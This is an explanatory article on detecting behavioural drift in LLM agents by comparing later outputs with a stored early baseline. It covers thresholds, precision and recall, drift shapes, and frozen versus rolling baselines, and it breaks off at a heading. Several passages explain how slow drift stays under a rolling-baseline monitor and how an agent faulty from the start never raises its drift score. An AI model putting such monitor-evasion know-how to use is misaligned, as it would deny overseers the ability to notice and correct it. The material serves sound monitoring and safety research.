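# Detecting behavioural drift in LLM agents against their own early behaviour

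## Comparing an agent with its earlier self

Behavioural drift detection means watching a running AI system for lasting changes in how it behaves. For systems built on large language models (LLMs), one method is to store the system's early output and measure how far its later output has moved from it. When the distance passes a set limit, the monitor flags the system for a person to review. Nobody has to define bad behaviour in advance or collect examples of it, but the method assumes that the system behaved acceptably at the start, which may not be true.

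### Agents and their logs

An LLM takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly calls an LLM and acts on its output. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) breaks this cycle into steps. The program assembles a text from the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored memory and a list of available tools. The model generates an output, and the program reads an action from it, such as a database query or a message to a customer. The tool or the outside world returns a result, the program adds it to the agent's state, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is a round, or a turn if the agent is simply talking with one other party.

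"Agent" here means a model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Behaviour can therefore change while the model stays the same, for instance because the agent's memory has filled with old conversations.

A log records what every agent wrote and did in each round. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes such logs as semi-structured because the logging software sets the identifiers, timings and links between successive calls, while the contents are mostly free text. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Their record of each step contains its number, the acting agent's name and identifier, the agent's complete input and its output, and the arguments and result of any tool call.

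Many logs are incomplete. An earlier collection of 184 failures kept only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of those cases a developer could not reliably work out which agent and which step had caused the failure. A drift monitor can run on outputs alone, but missing inputs also make it hard to distinguish an agent that has changed from one that has received a different job.

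### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent choosing its first action in a refund dispute. It looks up the order with probability 64%, escalates the case with 20%, asks a clarifying question with 14% and denies the request with 2%. Five runs of the same case would all start with the same action only about one time in ten, and once the first action differs, everything the agent sees afterwards differs too.

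A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. In the toy example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading option from 64% to 87%. Even at temperature zero, where the procedure always takes the most probable token, outputs often differ between runs of the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to server load. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Agents' behaviour also varies for reasons that no model setting controls, such as a web page changing between two visits or a database timing out.

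Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how large this ordinary variation is by sending identical prompts, 20 or 30 times each, to two small models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b. At temperature zero the number of distinct answers came to 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7 it was 99% for both. Two answers to the same prompt then overlapped by only about half: of all the words that appeared in either answer, roughly one in two appeared in both. These are counts of wording, so a harmless paraphrase registers as a difference, and the experiment used single prompts rather than agents at work. Still, it gives a sense of how restless the raw text is when nothing has happened. (Nicholson's own name for this variation is "baseline behavioural drift", which is unfortunate, since the models did not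 change between runs.)

### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour, beyond its ordinary variation from output to output. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) studies agents that move to a new underlying model. It counts a difference between the old agent and the new one as drift only if it exceeds the variation between independent runs of the same agent. A monitor can apply the same test to one agent's early and late behaviour.

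*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines drift more narrowly, as a progressive degradation of behaviour, decision quality and coordination between agents. The distance between two sets of texts can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether it has got worse. An agent that gradually learns what its user wants, for example, also moves away from its first outputs. The neutral definition, which counts any change as drift, is therefore safer for this kind of monitor.

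### The monitor in five steps

1. **Collect early outputs.** The monitor stores what the agent produced in its first rounds. These outputs are the baseline.
2. **Turn outputs into numbers.** The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers standing for a text, built so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Simple counts also work, such as how often the agent calls each tool or how long its replies run.
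3. **Compute a drift score.** This is a single number for how far later outputs lie from the baseline. In the simplest version, the monitor averages the baseline embeddings into one point and measures the distance from that point to each new output.
4. **Compare the score with a threshold.** The threshold is the drift score above which the monitor flags the agent. A sensible threshold lies towards the top of the scores that an unchanged agent produces through ordinary variation. Statisticians call that spread of scores the null distribution.
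5. **Flag.** A flag, or alarm, is the monitor's mark that somebody should look at the agent.

Rath's design illustrates these steps. It uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and combines twelve measures, including embedding similarity, tool choice and reply length, into a weighted index from 0 to 1. An index of 1 means perfect stability, so the scale runs opposite to a drift score. The monitor computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises a flag when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Rath tested the design on 847 simulated workflows and no real logs, so it is more useful as an illustration of the steps than as support for the values 20, 50 and 0.75. *Recursive Governance* (2026) handles the fourth step more carefully. It resamples reference data to estimate how high the score gets when nothing has changed, then sets the threshold to flag a chosen share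 of windows from an unchanged system.

A false alarm is a flag on an agent that has not changed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of checks on unchanged agents that raise one. In practice this rate is never zero. It also means little without its unit. A rate of one per cent per round is very different from one per cent per agent or one per cent per log, because an agent that runs for many rounds is checked many times, and each check can raise a false alarm.

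Two further measures of the monitor's accuracy are precision, the share of flagged agents that have really drifted, and recall, the share of drifted agents that the monitor flags. Suppose that ten agents have drifted and the monitor flags eight agents, six of them correctly. Precision is then six out of eight, or 75%, and recall is six out of ten, or 60%. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls because more unchanged agents are flagged. The detection delay, which is the number of rounds between the start of drift and the flag, also matters because a correct flag is of limited use if it arrives after the damage is done.

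### Other things to compare an agent with

Wang and colleagues note that some detectors learn what is normal from earlier runs, while others test for patterns specified in advance. A self-baseline, which compares an agent with its own past behaviour, is also learned, but it can be learned from the start of the current run alone. Detectors can instead compare the agent with one of three other references.

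**Written rules** are the most familiar approach. An operator lists forbidden tools, spending limits or privacy requirements, and software checks each action against the list. It is clear what a broken rule means, and the check can block an action before it happens, which a drift score computed from finished outputs cannot do. But somebody has to foresee each problem and state it precisely, and the check misses anything the list leaves out. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, also argues that rules which judge actions one at a time cannot detect a slow shift in the mix of permitted actions.

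An agent can be compared with **its peers**, so nobody has to write a standard for its behaviour. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores each agent by its average dissimilarity to all the agents in the same system. The detector trains on a small amount of normal interaction and needs no labelled attacks. Peer comparison requires several agents doing comparable work. It misses a change that all of them share, and it can flag an agent whose role was unusual from the start.

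**A fixed description of good behaviour** is looser than a rule. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, uses a small set of anchor texts to represent wanted and unwanted behaviour. It embeds each prompt as the user sends it, subtracts the prompt's similarity to the unwanted anchors from its similarity to the wanted ones, and classes the result as aligned, neutral or deviation. The choice of anchors affected accuracy more than the choice of embedding model or the method of combining the similarities, so the quality of any monitor of this kind depends on how well somebody wrote the description. Using a second LLM as a judge does not remove the difficulty, because such judges, according to *Hodoscope* (2026), generally work from a kind of misbehaviour that somebody has already at least partly specified. Either kind of monitor is likely to miss behaviour that the description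 omits.

**The self-baseline** needs only the agent's stored early outputs, with no description, peers or labels. Fernandez, for example, builds the reference from the first 50 steps and never updates it. Because each agent is compared with itself, a terse style or an unusual job doesn't raise its drift score if it was there from the start. The method assumes that the agent began well. If its instructions were faulty from the first round, its later outputs will resemble its early ones, and its drift score will stay low for as long as it keeps misbehaving in the same way. The comparison also can't show why outputs changed, since a new assignment, a new user and a corrupted memory can all move them by the same distance.

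One way to weaken the assumption is to choose the reference runs for their quality. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) does this with the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network just before the agent acts. It takes their mean and standard deviation over trusted, successful runs and scores each new step by its distance from that mean. The method uses no examples of failure, but somebody has to know which runs succeeded, and for an agent with an open-ended job, perhaps nobody has checked. A self-baseline doesn't need this check because it assumes the opening rounds were good.

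### Forty agents, sixty rounds

In the invented example used throughout, a company runs 40 agents and logs 60 rounds for each. Each agent's first 10 rounds form its baseline, and the monitor watches the remaining 50. Four agents drift at some point after their baselines end. The other 36 vary from round to round, as any agent does, but do not drift. The base rate, meaning the share of agents that have really drifted, is therefore 10%.

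The monitor has no list of the four agents that drift. It has 2,400 agent outputs, 400 of which belong to baselines. If it computes one drift score per agent in each monitored round, it compares 2,000 scores with the threshold, 1,800 of them for agents that never drift.

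## How agents change over long conversations

One of the four drifting agents in the example might switch roles between one round and the next, while another might change slightly in every round. The pattern of change affects how high the drift score rises and how long it stays there, and therefore which monitors detect it. Researchers have tracked such changes with personality questionnaires, LLM judges, measurements inside the model and fixed test questions, and the results depend heavily on the method.

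### Personality questionnaires

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that compared nine models. Each model held 20 conversations in which two copies of it discussed 36 personal themes from a psychology experiment on closeness between people. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the researchers gave the agents 14 questionnaires, which yield 40 scores for traits such as extraversion, empathy and attachment anxiety. They counted a score as stable if statistical tests found no significant change across the three points.

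The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 kept 23 of the 40 scores stable, while the 70-billion version kept 6 and the 405-billion version kept 7. The larger model was also less stable than the smaller one in the Mixtral and Qwen families, and GPT-4o kept only 5 scores stable. Choi and colleagues concluded that larger models drift more, and attributed this to the personal histories these models invented, which stayed in the conversation and shaped later answers. The small models often replied that, as an AI, they had no such experiences, so part of their stability came from declining to take part. In a later simulation, *MicroVerse* (2026), agents can even revise the written profile that describes them.

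Assigning a persona gave mixed results. Depending on the type of persona, LLaMA 405B kept 10 or 16 scores stable, but GPT-4o kept 2 or 6, about as many as without one. The first questionnaires came a third of the way through the conversation, so the tests could not detect a change that was complete by then.

### Taking on the partner's role

A change of role is easier to recognise than a shift in questionnaire scores. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired customer agents with seller agents and looked for conversations in which one agent began to talk like the other. For instance, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer would start proposing packages as though it worked for the hotel. The experiment combined 22 customer models with three sellers, for a total of 66 configurations, and produced more than 2,500 conversations about hotels, cars, industrial supplies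 and medical consultations.

GPT-4o judged each completed conversation and identified the first message that didn't fit its sender's role. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 91% of a sample of 150. In the three commercial settings, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. The size effect was absent in these settings, where Llama 3.1 echoed in 11.5% of conversations at 8 billion parameters and 9.1% at 70 billion.

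Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that often ended before turn 10, and became more likely as the conversation went on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds. A common hypothesis in that work is that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer. That would explain why most models began echoing late, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which echoed least often, began around turns 3 and 4.

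Echoing looks sudden in these data, partly because the judge had to name a single message where it began, even if the agent slid into its partner's role gradually. Shekkizhar and colleagues also searched for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed task. Their data therefore show that an agent can echo its partner and still complete the task, but not whether echoing makes failure more likely.

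Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%. Requiring the agent to state its role in every message brought the rate below 10% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested. Restating the role every few turns disrupted the flow of the conversation.

### The time to a first lapse

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, analysed the time until an agent's first lapse, much as a medical study analyses the time until a relapse. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) took the same approach to conversations under adversarial attack. The central quantity is the hazard, the probability that an agent lapses at a given step if it has not lapsed before.

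Bogdanov and colleagues gave LLM agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. The researchers ran this 84,540 times with eight small or older models, varying the agent's persona, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself first. About one run in six ended early, and 6.2% ended at the first step.

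The risk of a lapse over the run varied by model. It stayed low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 lapsed mostly at the start. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk peaked early and again late in the run.

A flat hazard, meaning a constant chance of lapsing at each step, produces late lapses without any drift. If an agent has a 1% chance of lapsing at every step, about 18% of its runs will contain a lapse within 20 steps. An agent that lapses at step 15 may be exactly the same as it was at step 1 and have just had more chances to lapse. A hazard that rises late in the run is better evidence of change. A falling hazard is ambiguous because runs under the conditions most likely to cause lapses tend to end first, which leaves the steadier runs and lowers the average risk even if no single agent becomes steadier. Some conditions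 made lapses far more likely than others. For example, telling the agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of a lapse at each step by 8.65, compared with an adult persona.

The first lapse also ended the run, so the experiment could not reveal whether an agent would have recovered.

### Is coding stable?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about coding, one of the main uses of LLM agents. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured change inside the model. They recorded the activations of three open-weight models playing 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. The Assistant Axis is the line in these activations from the average character to the model's ordinary manner. A reply's position on this line indicates how assistant-like the model's internal state was when the model wrote it.

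Other LLMs played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. The models stayed within their normal range when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In a separate test, replies further from the assistant end tended to come before more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

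The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on the model's previous position. This is not certain, because messages within one conversation resemble each other. A late message in a therapy session, for example, also reflects the subject of the earlier ones. If the inference is right, much of this movement should reverse when the subject changes back. It would then not be drift in the sense of a lasting change, although it would still raise a monitor's drift score.

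Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied 57 real sessions that users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI had donated. The session they examined most closely ran to 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Their method has four steps:

1. Copy the conversation as it stood at a chosen point.
2. Ask the model a fixed question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?"
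3. Score the answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fits the usual assistant manner, with an LLM as judge. An answer that disclaims any preference scores high, while "Python" with enthusiastic reasons scores low.
4. Discard the copy, so that the question cannot affect the rest of the session.

One way to measure drift is to ask the model the same question after a real session and after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. It separates the effect of the session's content from the effect of its length.

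In the main session, 17 of 23 models showed a gap of at least 0.30. GPT-5-mini had a larger gap than GPT-5 (0.65 against 0.28), which is further evidence against the idea that bigger models drift more. Models tested in September 2026 still differed widely, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Models almost never showed a gap on factual questions, such as the capital of France.

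The change usually came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6's gap was still near zero after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear change in 1,500 steps. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then shrank slightly. Compaction, in which the software replaces older conversation with a summary, made almost no difference on average over 169 occasions.

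These numbers should be treated with some caution because all 23 models read the same session, which a Claude model had produced, so most were continuing another model's transcript. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. It averaged 0.17 across the 57 sessions with the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed better on which models drift more. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, shifted the answers by about as much as the real history. The presence of real working text therefore seems to cause the shift, rather than anything that builds up over a particular session.

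The two studies mostly measured different things. Lu and colleagues observed models while they answered coding requests. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal, and demands that a model describe its own experience are among the messages that moved models along the Assistant Axis. So a model can handle every coding request normally and still describe itself differently when asked. The real sessions were longer, but that probably explains little of the difference in results, since three of the four Claude models tested for onset had changed by step 25.

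One experiment by Ding and colleagues links the two measures. Both teams used Qwen 3 32B, and Ding and colleagues tried to undo its drift by pushing its activations back towards the assistant end of the axis. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers did not, and their average score fell by 0.24. The test covered only one layer of one model at a few strengths, but it suggests that a model's position on the axis and its answers about itself can change separately.

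A monitor that reads only ordinary coding output could miss both kinds of change, although some of the shift does appear there. When told to give one command without preamble, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reply at one late point that was 13.8 times as long as its reply after filler. Formats that fixed every character were unaffected. An operator could also use the copying method directly if the log keeps each agent's complete input. The question is always the same, so a new assignment can affect the answer only through the preceding text.

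### Does drift settle at a level?

Many people expect small departures to accumulate, so that an agent moves further away the longer it runs. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, in *Drift No More?*, argue that the distance instead settles at an equilibrium. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token lay from those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, the model of drift is:

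Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic tendency to move up or down from the current level, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero. Suppose the equilibrium is 10 and each turn closes 30% of the remaining distance. Without noise, a model that starts at 0 moves to 3, then 5.1, then about 6.6, and reaches 9.7 after ten turns.

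To test this, Dongre and colleagues had models rewrite a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made increasingly contrary requests. They then fitted a straight line relating the change in divergence from each turn to the next to its current value. A negative slope means that high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise. The slope was −1.05 for LLaMA 3.1 70B, with an estimated equilibrium of 14.8, and −1.43 for the 8B version, with an estimated equilibrium of 20.4.

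This is weaker support than it seems. Pure noise around a fixed level would also give a slope of −1, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a more typical one. If the values are only noise, the model never drifted and nothing is pulling it back. The data do count against runaway growth over eight turns, but they don't show a model that drifts and then stops. They also measure distance from GPT-4.1, and a model can keep that distance constant while moving far from its own first outputs. Ding and colleagues offer better evidence of levelling off, because their gap appears early and then stays roughly level through much longer sessions.

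Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of simulated customer-service conversations. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for the 8B model to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

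Reminders had a much larger effect in the coding sessions. With Sonnet 5, a short exchange that restated the assistant's identity raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. But the reminder included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the answers to the test questions. Exchanges of the same form on unrelated topics, such as unit conversion, raised the score to about 2, so some of the recovery came from the interruption itself.

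### Four shapes in the example log

The pattern of drift over time can vary even within one experiment. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) places agents with extreme views among ordinary ones and scores how far the group moves towards those views over at most five rounds. In an epidemic scenario, over 96% of the final shift appeared in the first round. In a financial crisis, the shift grew steadily through all five. In an election, three of the models settled after two rounds, while Claude agents moved strongly at first and then largely returned. The average shift among the non-extremist Claude agents fell from 2.46 to 0.74, so a single measurement at the end would have missed most of the movement. A return may also be temporary. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that an agent pursuing an attacker's goal may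 happen to take a few legitimate steps before it deviates again.

Suppose each of the four drifting agents in the example follows one of these shapes. An unchanged agent has a typical drift score of 1.0, and the threshold is 2.0. The scores below are invented and leave out the noise between rounds.

| Agent | Shape of change | Round 15 | Round 25 | Round 35 | Round 45 | Round 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
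| A | Sudden, at round 30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | Gradual, from round 15 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| C | Levelling off | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| D | Reversing | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The monitor flags agent A as soon as it changes. Agent B starts to drift after round 15 but doesn't cross the threshold until just after round 40, so the detection delay is about 25 rounds. Agent C never crosses it, so detecting C requires either a lower threshold or a method that adds up small excesses over many rounds. Agent D is above the threshold around round 25, but a check at the end of the log finds nothing unusual.

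Real agents may change earlier than these four, which change at round 10. Echoing typically began around turn 8, and Sonnet 4.5 answered differently after one step of a coding session, so changes that early would fall inside the baseline.

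## Choosing the early outputs that count as normal

Whether a monitor can detect a change at round 8 depends on where the baseline ends. A baseline that starts at round s and contains b consecutive outputs covers rounds s to s + b − 1, and the monitor scores every later output. In the example log, s is 1 and b is 10, so round 8 falls inside the baseline. The operator also has to decide whether to leave out any of the baseline outputs and whether to keep the baseline fixed for the rest of the log.

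### Lengths in use

The shortest possible baseline is a single output. Luo and Laban (2026) used one in *SPASM*, a framework for simulating conversations between two LLMs. They asked an agent fixed questions about concerns, emotions and motivations before its conversation began, repeated them during the conversation, and measured drift as the embedding distance between each new answer and the first one. The conversation cannot have affected the first answer, but that answer is a sample of one. Luo and Laban limited the random variation by running the models at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.7, the two models that Nicholson tested gave a different answer almost every time, so the distance from one stored answer would partly reflect chance.

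Rath used the first 20 interactions as the baseline. The simulated workflows ranged from 5 to 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127, so the shortest ended before their baseline was complete. Fernandez used 50 steps. In the main simulations, drift began immediately after those steps, so the baselines were free of drift by design, which may not be true of baselines taken from real logs.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj ask for the longest baselines in *Recursive Governance*, with at least 500 samples for agents in the highest risk tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. These samples come from tests before deployment, not from the opening rounds of the job. All of these lengths are design choices and are not necessarily the best for another system.

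### Noise and contamination

A longer baseline gives a steadier reference. Suppose the monitor tracks one quantity, such as reply length, and compares the average of b baseline outputs with the average of n later ones. If outputs vary independently with variance σ², the difference between the two averages has a variance of

σ² (1/b + 1/n)

even when the agent has not changed. The noise in the distance between averaged embeddings, according to Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, depends on the two sample sizes in the same way. Once b is much larger than n, most of the noise comes from the later outputs, and lengthening the baseline further achieves little. Neighbouring outputs in a real log also tend to resemble each other, so ten of them in a row usually carry less information than ten independent ones.

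A long baseline can be contaminated by outputs from after the drift began. These move its average towards the new behaviour, so the distance measured later is too small. Suppose an agent changes abruptly at round 8, about when echoing began in the conversations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied. A 10-round baseline then contains seven old outputs and three new ones, and the monitor measures only 70% of the change.

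The table below combines the two effects. It assumes that the change is as large as the standard deviation of a single output and that the monitor averages ten outputs from after the change.

| Baseline length | Noise (standard deviations of one output) | Share of the change still visible | Visible change ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 100% | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 100% | 2.03 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 70% | 1.57 |
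| 20 | 0.39 | 35% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 14% | 0.40 |

The best baseline length here is seven rounds, right up to the change, but nobody knows in advance when an agent will change. If this one had changed at round 40, a baseline of 20 rounds would have done better than one of 10. A baseline of 50 rounds does worse here than a single output, because it consists almost entirely of the behaviour the monitor is supposed to detect.

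A long baseline also delays the first possible alarm. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested monitors on 100-turn conversations. The main design averaged each measure over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34.

### When the first rounds are unlike the rest

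Agents often begin with work that they will not repeat. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) examined the first turns of agents that use a command line. Almost all the agents began by inspecting their environment, and only 4.0% of first turns consisted purely of actions that changed something. More than half of the agents, however, both inspected and changed something in that turn.

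Early outputs can also come from different inputs than later ones. In the group discussions in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), each agent writes its first reply alone and sees other agents' reasoning only from round 2. A monitor that used round 1 as the baseline could therefore flag the effect of joining a discussion as drift.

An operator can skip the first round or two, or remove outputs that have no content. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) labels messages of under 15 words with nothing substantive, such as greetings. A human annotator and an LLM agreed on which messages qualified with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The monitor should apply the same filter to later rounds, otherwise a late "thanks, all done" will look like a change in behaviour. The drawback of skipping rounds is that an agent may change during them,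 as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the coding session that Ding and colleagues studied.

### When the task changes phase

A change of phase is harder to deal with because it can happen at any point and is often a sign of good work. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which coding agents tried to fix real software bugs. They describe two runs of 37 and 36 actions on the same bug. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. A monitor that used the first few actions as its baseline might well give the successful run the higher drift score, because that run included more kinds of work. Across all the runs, agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into checking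 succeeded more often.

The mix of actions also shifts within ordinary runs. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), writing fixes and running tests made up half of one agent's activity in the first fifth of its runs and 70% in the remainder. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which gives agents machine-learning research problems, agents similarly moved from listing and reading files to editing and running scripts.

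One remedy is to compare each phase of an agent's work with earlier examples of the same phase. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, label every step of a coding run as understanding, planning, implementing, debugging, validating or reporting. They assign the labels by fixed rules, which avoids the inconsistency of an LLM judge. They use the labels to compare different runs, but a drift monitor could keep a separate baseline for each label. This works for an agent that handles many short tasks, because its first few complete tasks can serve as the baseline. An agent with one long task may not validate anything until near the end, which leaves no early validation to compare with. Fixed questions like those of Luo and Laban avoid this problem, but somebody has to put them to the agent or to a copy of it.

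### Decline from the start

Some agents get worse from the first turn, so no choice of length gives a clean baseline. Şenol had models keep track of budgets, stocks and similar records over 100 turns. GPT-4o-mini answered 61% of questions correctly in turns 1 to 5, 25% in turns 6 to 20 and 9% after that. A baseline of the first 20 turns would average 34%, so the measured fall would be 25 percentage points instead of 52. A deployed monitor would lack the correct answers and have to use another measure, but including part of the decline in the baseline would shrink the measured change in the same way. If the whole decline takes place within the baseline, the drift score stays low while the agent performs badly, and rises if somebody repairs the agent.

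Şenol advises using a reference period free of the degradation that the monitor should detect. For these conversations, that means taking the reference from another source. Ding and colleagues' filler text provided one.

In a more extreme case, the agent is bad from the start and never declines. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of network security, points out that many automated programs are designed to run persistently and quietly in stable patterns. Stability over time is therefore not evidence of good intent. The anchor texts in *Nautilus Compass* would give such an agent a reference from outside the log. An operator can also test the agent before the baseline begins. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* describes a protocol that asks the agent about its commitment to a policy before giving it any task, but warns that an agent's stated commitment may not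 reveal a difference in what it does.

### Four criteria for certifying a baseline

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj call their baseline the Golden Path. It is the average embedding of the agent's written reasoning, and they require it to pass four checks before anyone relies on it.

1. Coverage: the test prompts must span the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and any hostile inputs found during development. Without this, ordinary but rare work would later look like drift.
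2. Internal consistency: the total variance of the embeddings must stay below a ceiling set for the agent's risk tier. If the samples are too scattered, their average may not resemble anything that the agent does.
3. Sample size: at least 500, 200 or 50 samples, depending on the tier, so that the average is a reliable estimate.
4. Human review: people must mark at least 10% of the samples as acceptable reasoning.

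Early outputs that cover a wider range of tasks are less consistent, because their embeddings are more scattered. An agent with several distinct jobs may need several baselines to achieve both coverage and consistency.

Human review is the only check that addresses an agent that was bad from the start, but it is weak in the lowest tier, where reviewers read only five samples (10% of 50). If one sample in ten contains bad reasoning, a reviewer who reads five at random has a 59% chance of seeing none of it. A reviewer who reads 50 of the 500 samples in the top tier has about a 0.5% chance of missing it. The criteria are sensible, but little evidence supports them. The paper's simulation used artificial vectors instead of reasoning texts, so it could not show whether human review improves a baseline.

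In the example log, ten outputs per agent is well below even the lowest tier. The company could still have somebody read all 400 baseline outputs, which might reveal an agent that was faulty from round 1, a fault its drift score would never detect.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline never changes, while a rolling baseline moves forward with the agent, so the monitor always compares the latest outputs with fairly recent ones. The distinction comes from research on concept drift (changes over time in a stream of data), which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) surveys. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) applies both to online shopping data. Its fixed version compares each new batch with one set of data from before the drift, and its moving version compares two adjacent sliding windows.

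The choice between a frozen baseline and a trailing one matters most for slow drift. Suppose an agent's drift score grows by 0.004 for each round between the two outputs compared, and the threshold is 0.10. Against a frozen baseline, the score reaches the threshold after 25 rounds (25 × 0.004 = 0.10) and keeps rising. Against a baseline that trails by 20 rounds, the score stops rising at 0.08 (20 × 0.004), which is below the threshold.

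| Rounds since the baseline | Score, frozen | Score, trailing by 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If the baseline trails the current round by 20 rounds and the threshold is 0.10, an agent that drifts by less than 0.005 per round can move any distance from its original behaviour without being flagged.

Fernandez simulated this effect with an agent whose share of safe tool choices fell gradually from 75% to 15%. The score from a detector with a 30-step rolling window peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 by the last step, which Fernandez attributes to the reference adapting to the drift. The score against the frozen baseline was still rising at the end, when it reached 0.217. The two scores measure different things, so their values are not comparable, but the rolling detector still registered the drift after 300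 steps. In two other scenarios, its score fell by less than 0.04 from the peak. Each scenario was run only once, and the arithmetic above is a stronger argument than the simulation.

Rolling baselines work well for sudden changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months and compared each block of 24 responses with the block next to it. This revealed 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. The monitor must catch a change while the two blocks still differ. In the example log, agent A changes abruptly at round 30. By round 50, a baseline that trails by 20 rounds would contain only the new behaviour, so A would look normal again.

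### The case for updating

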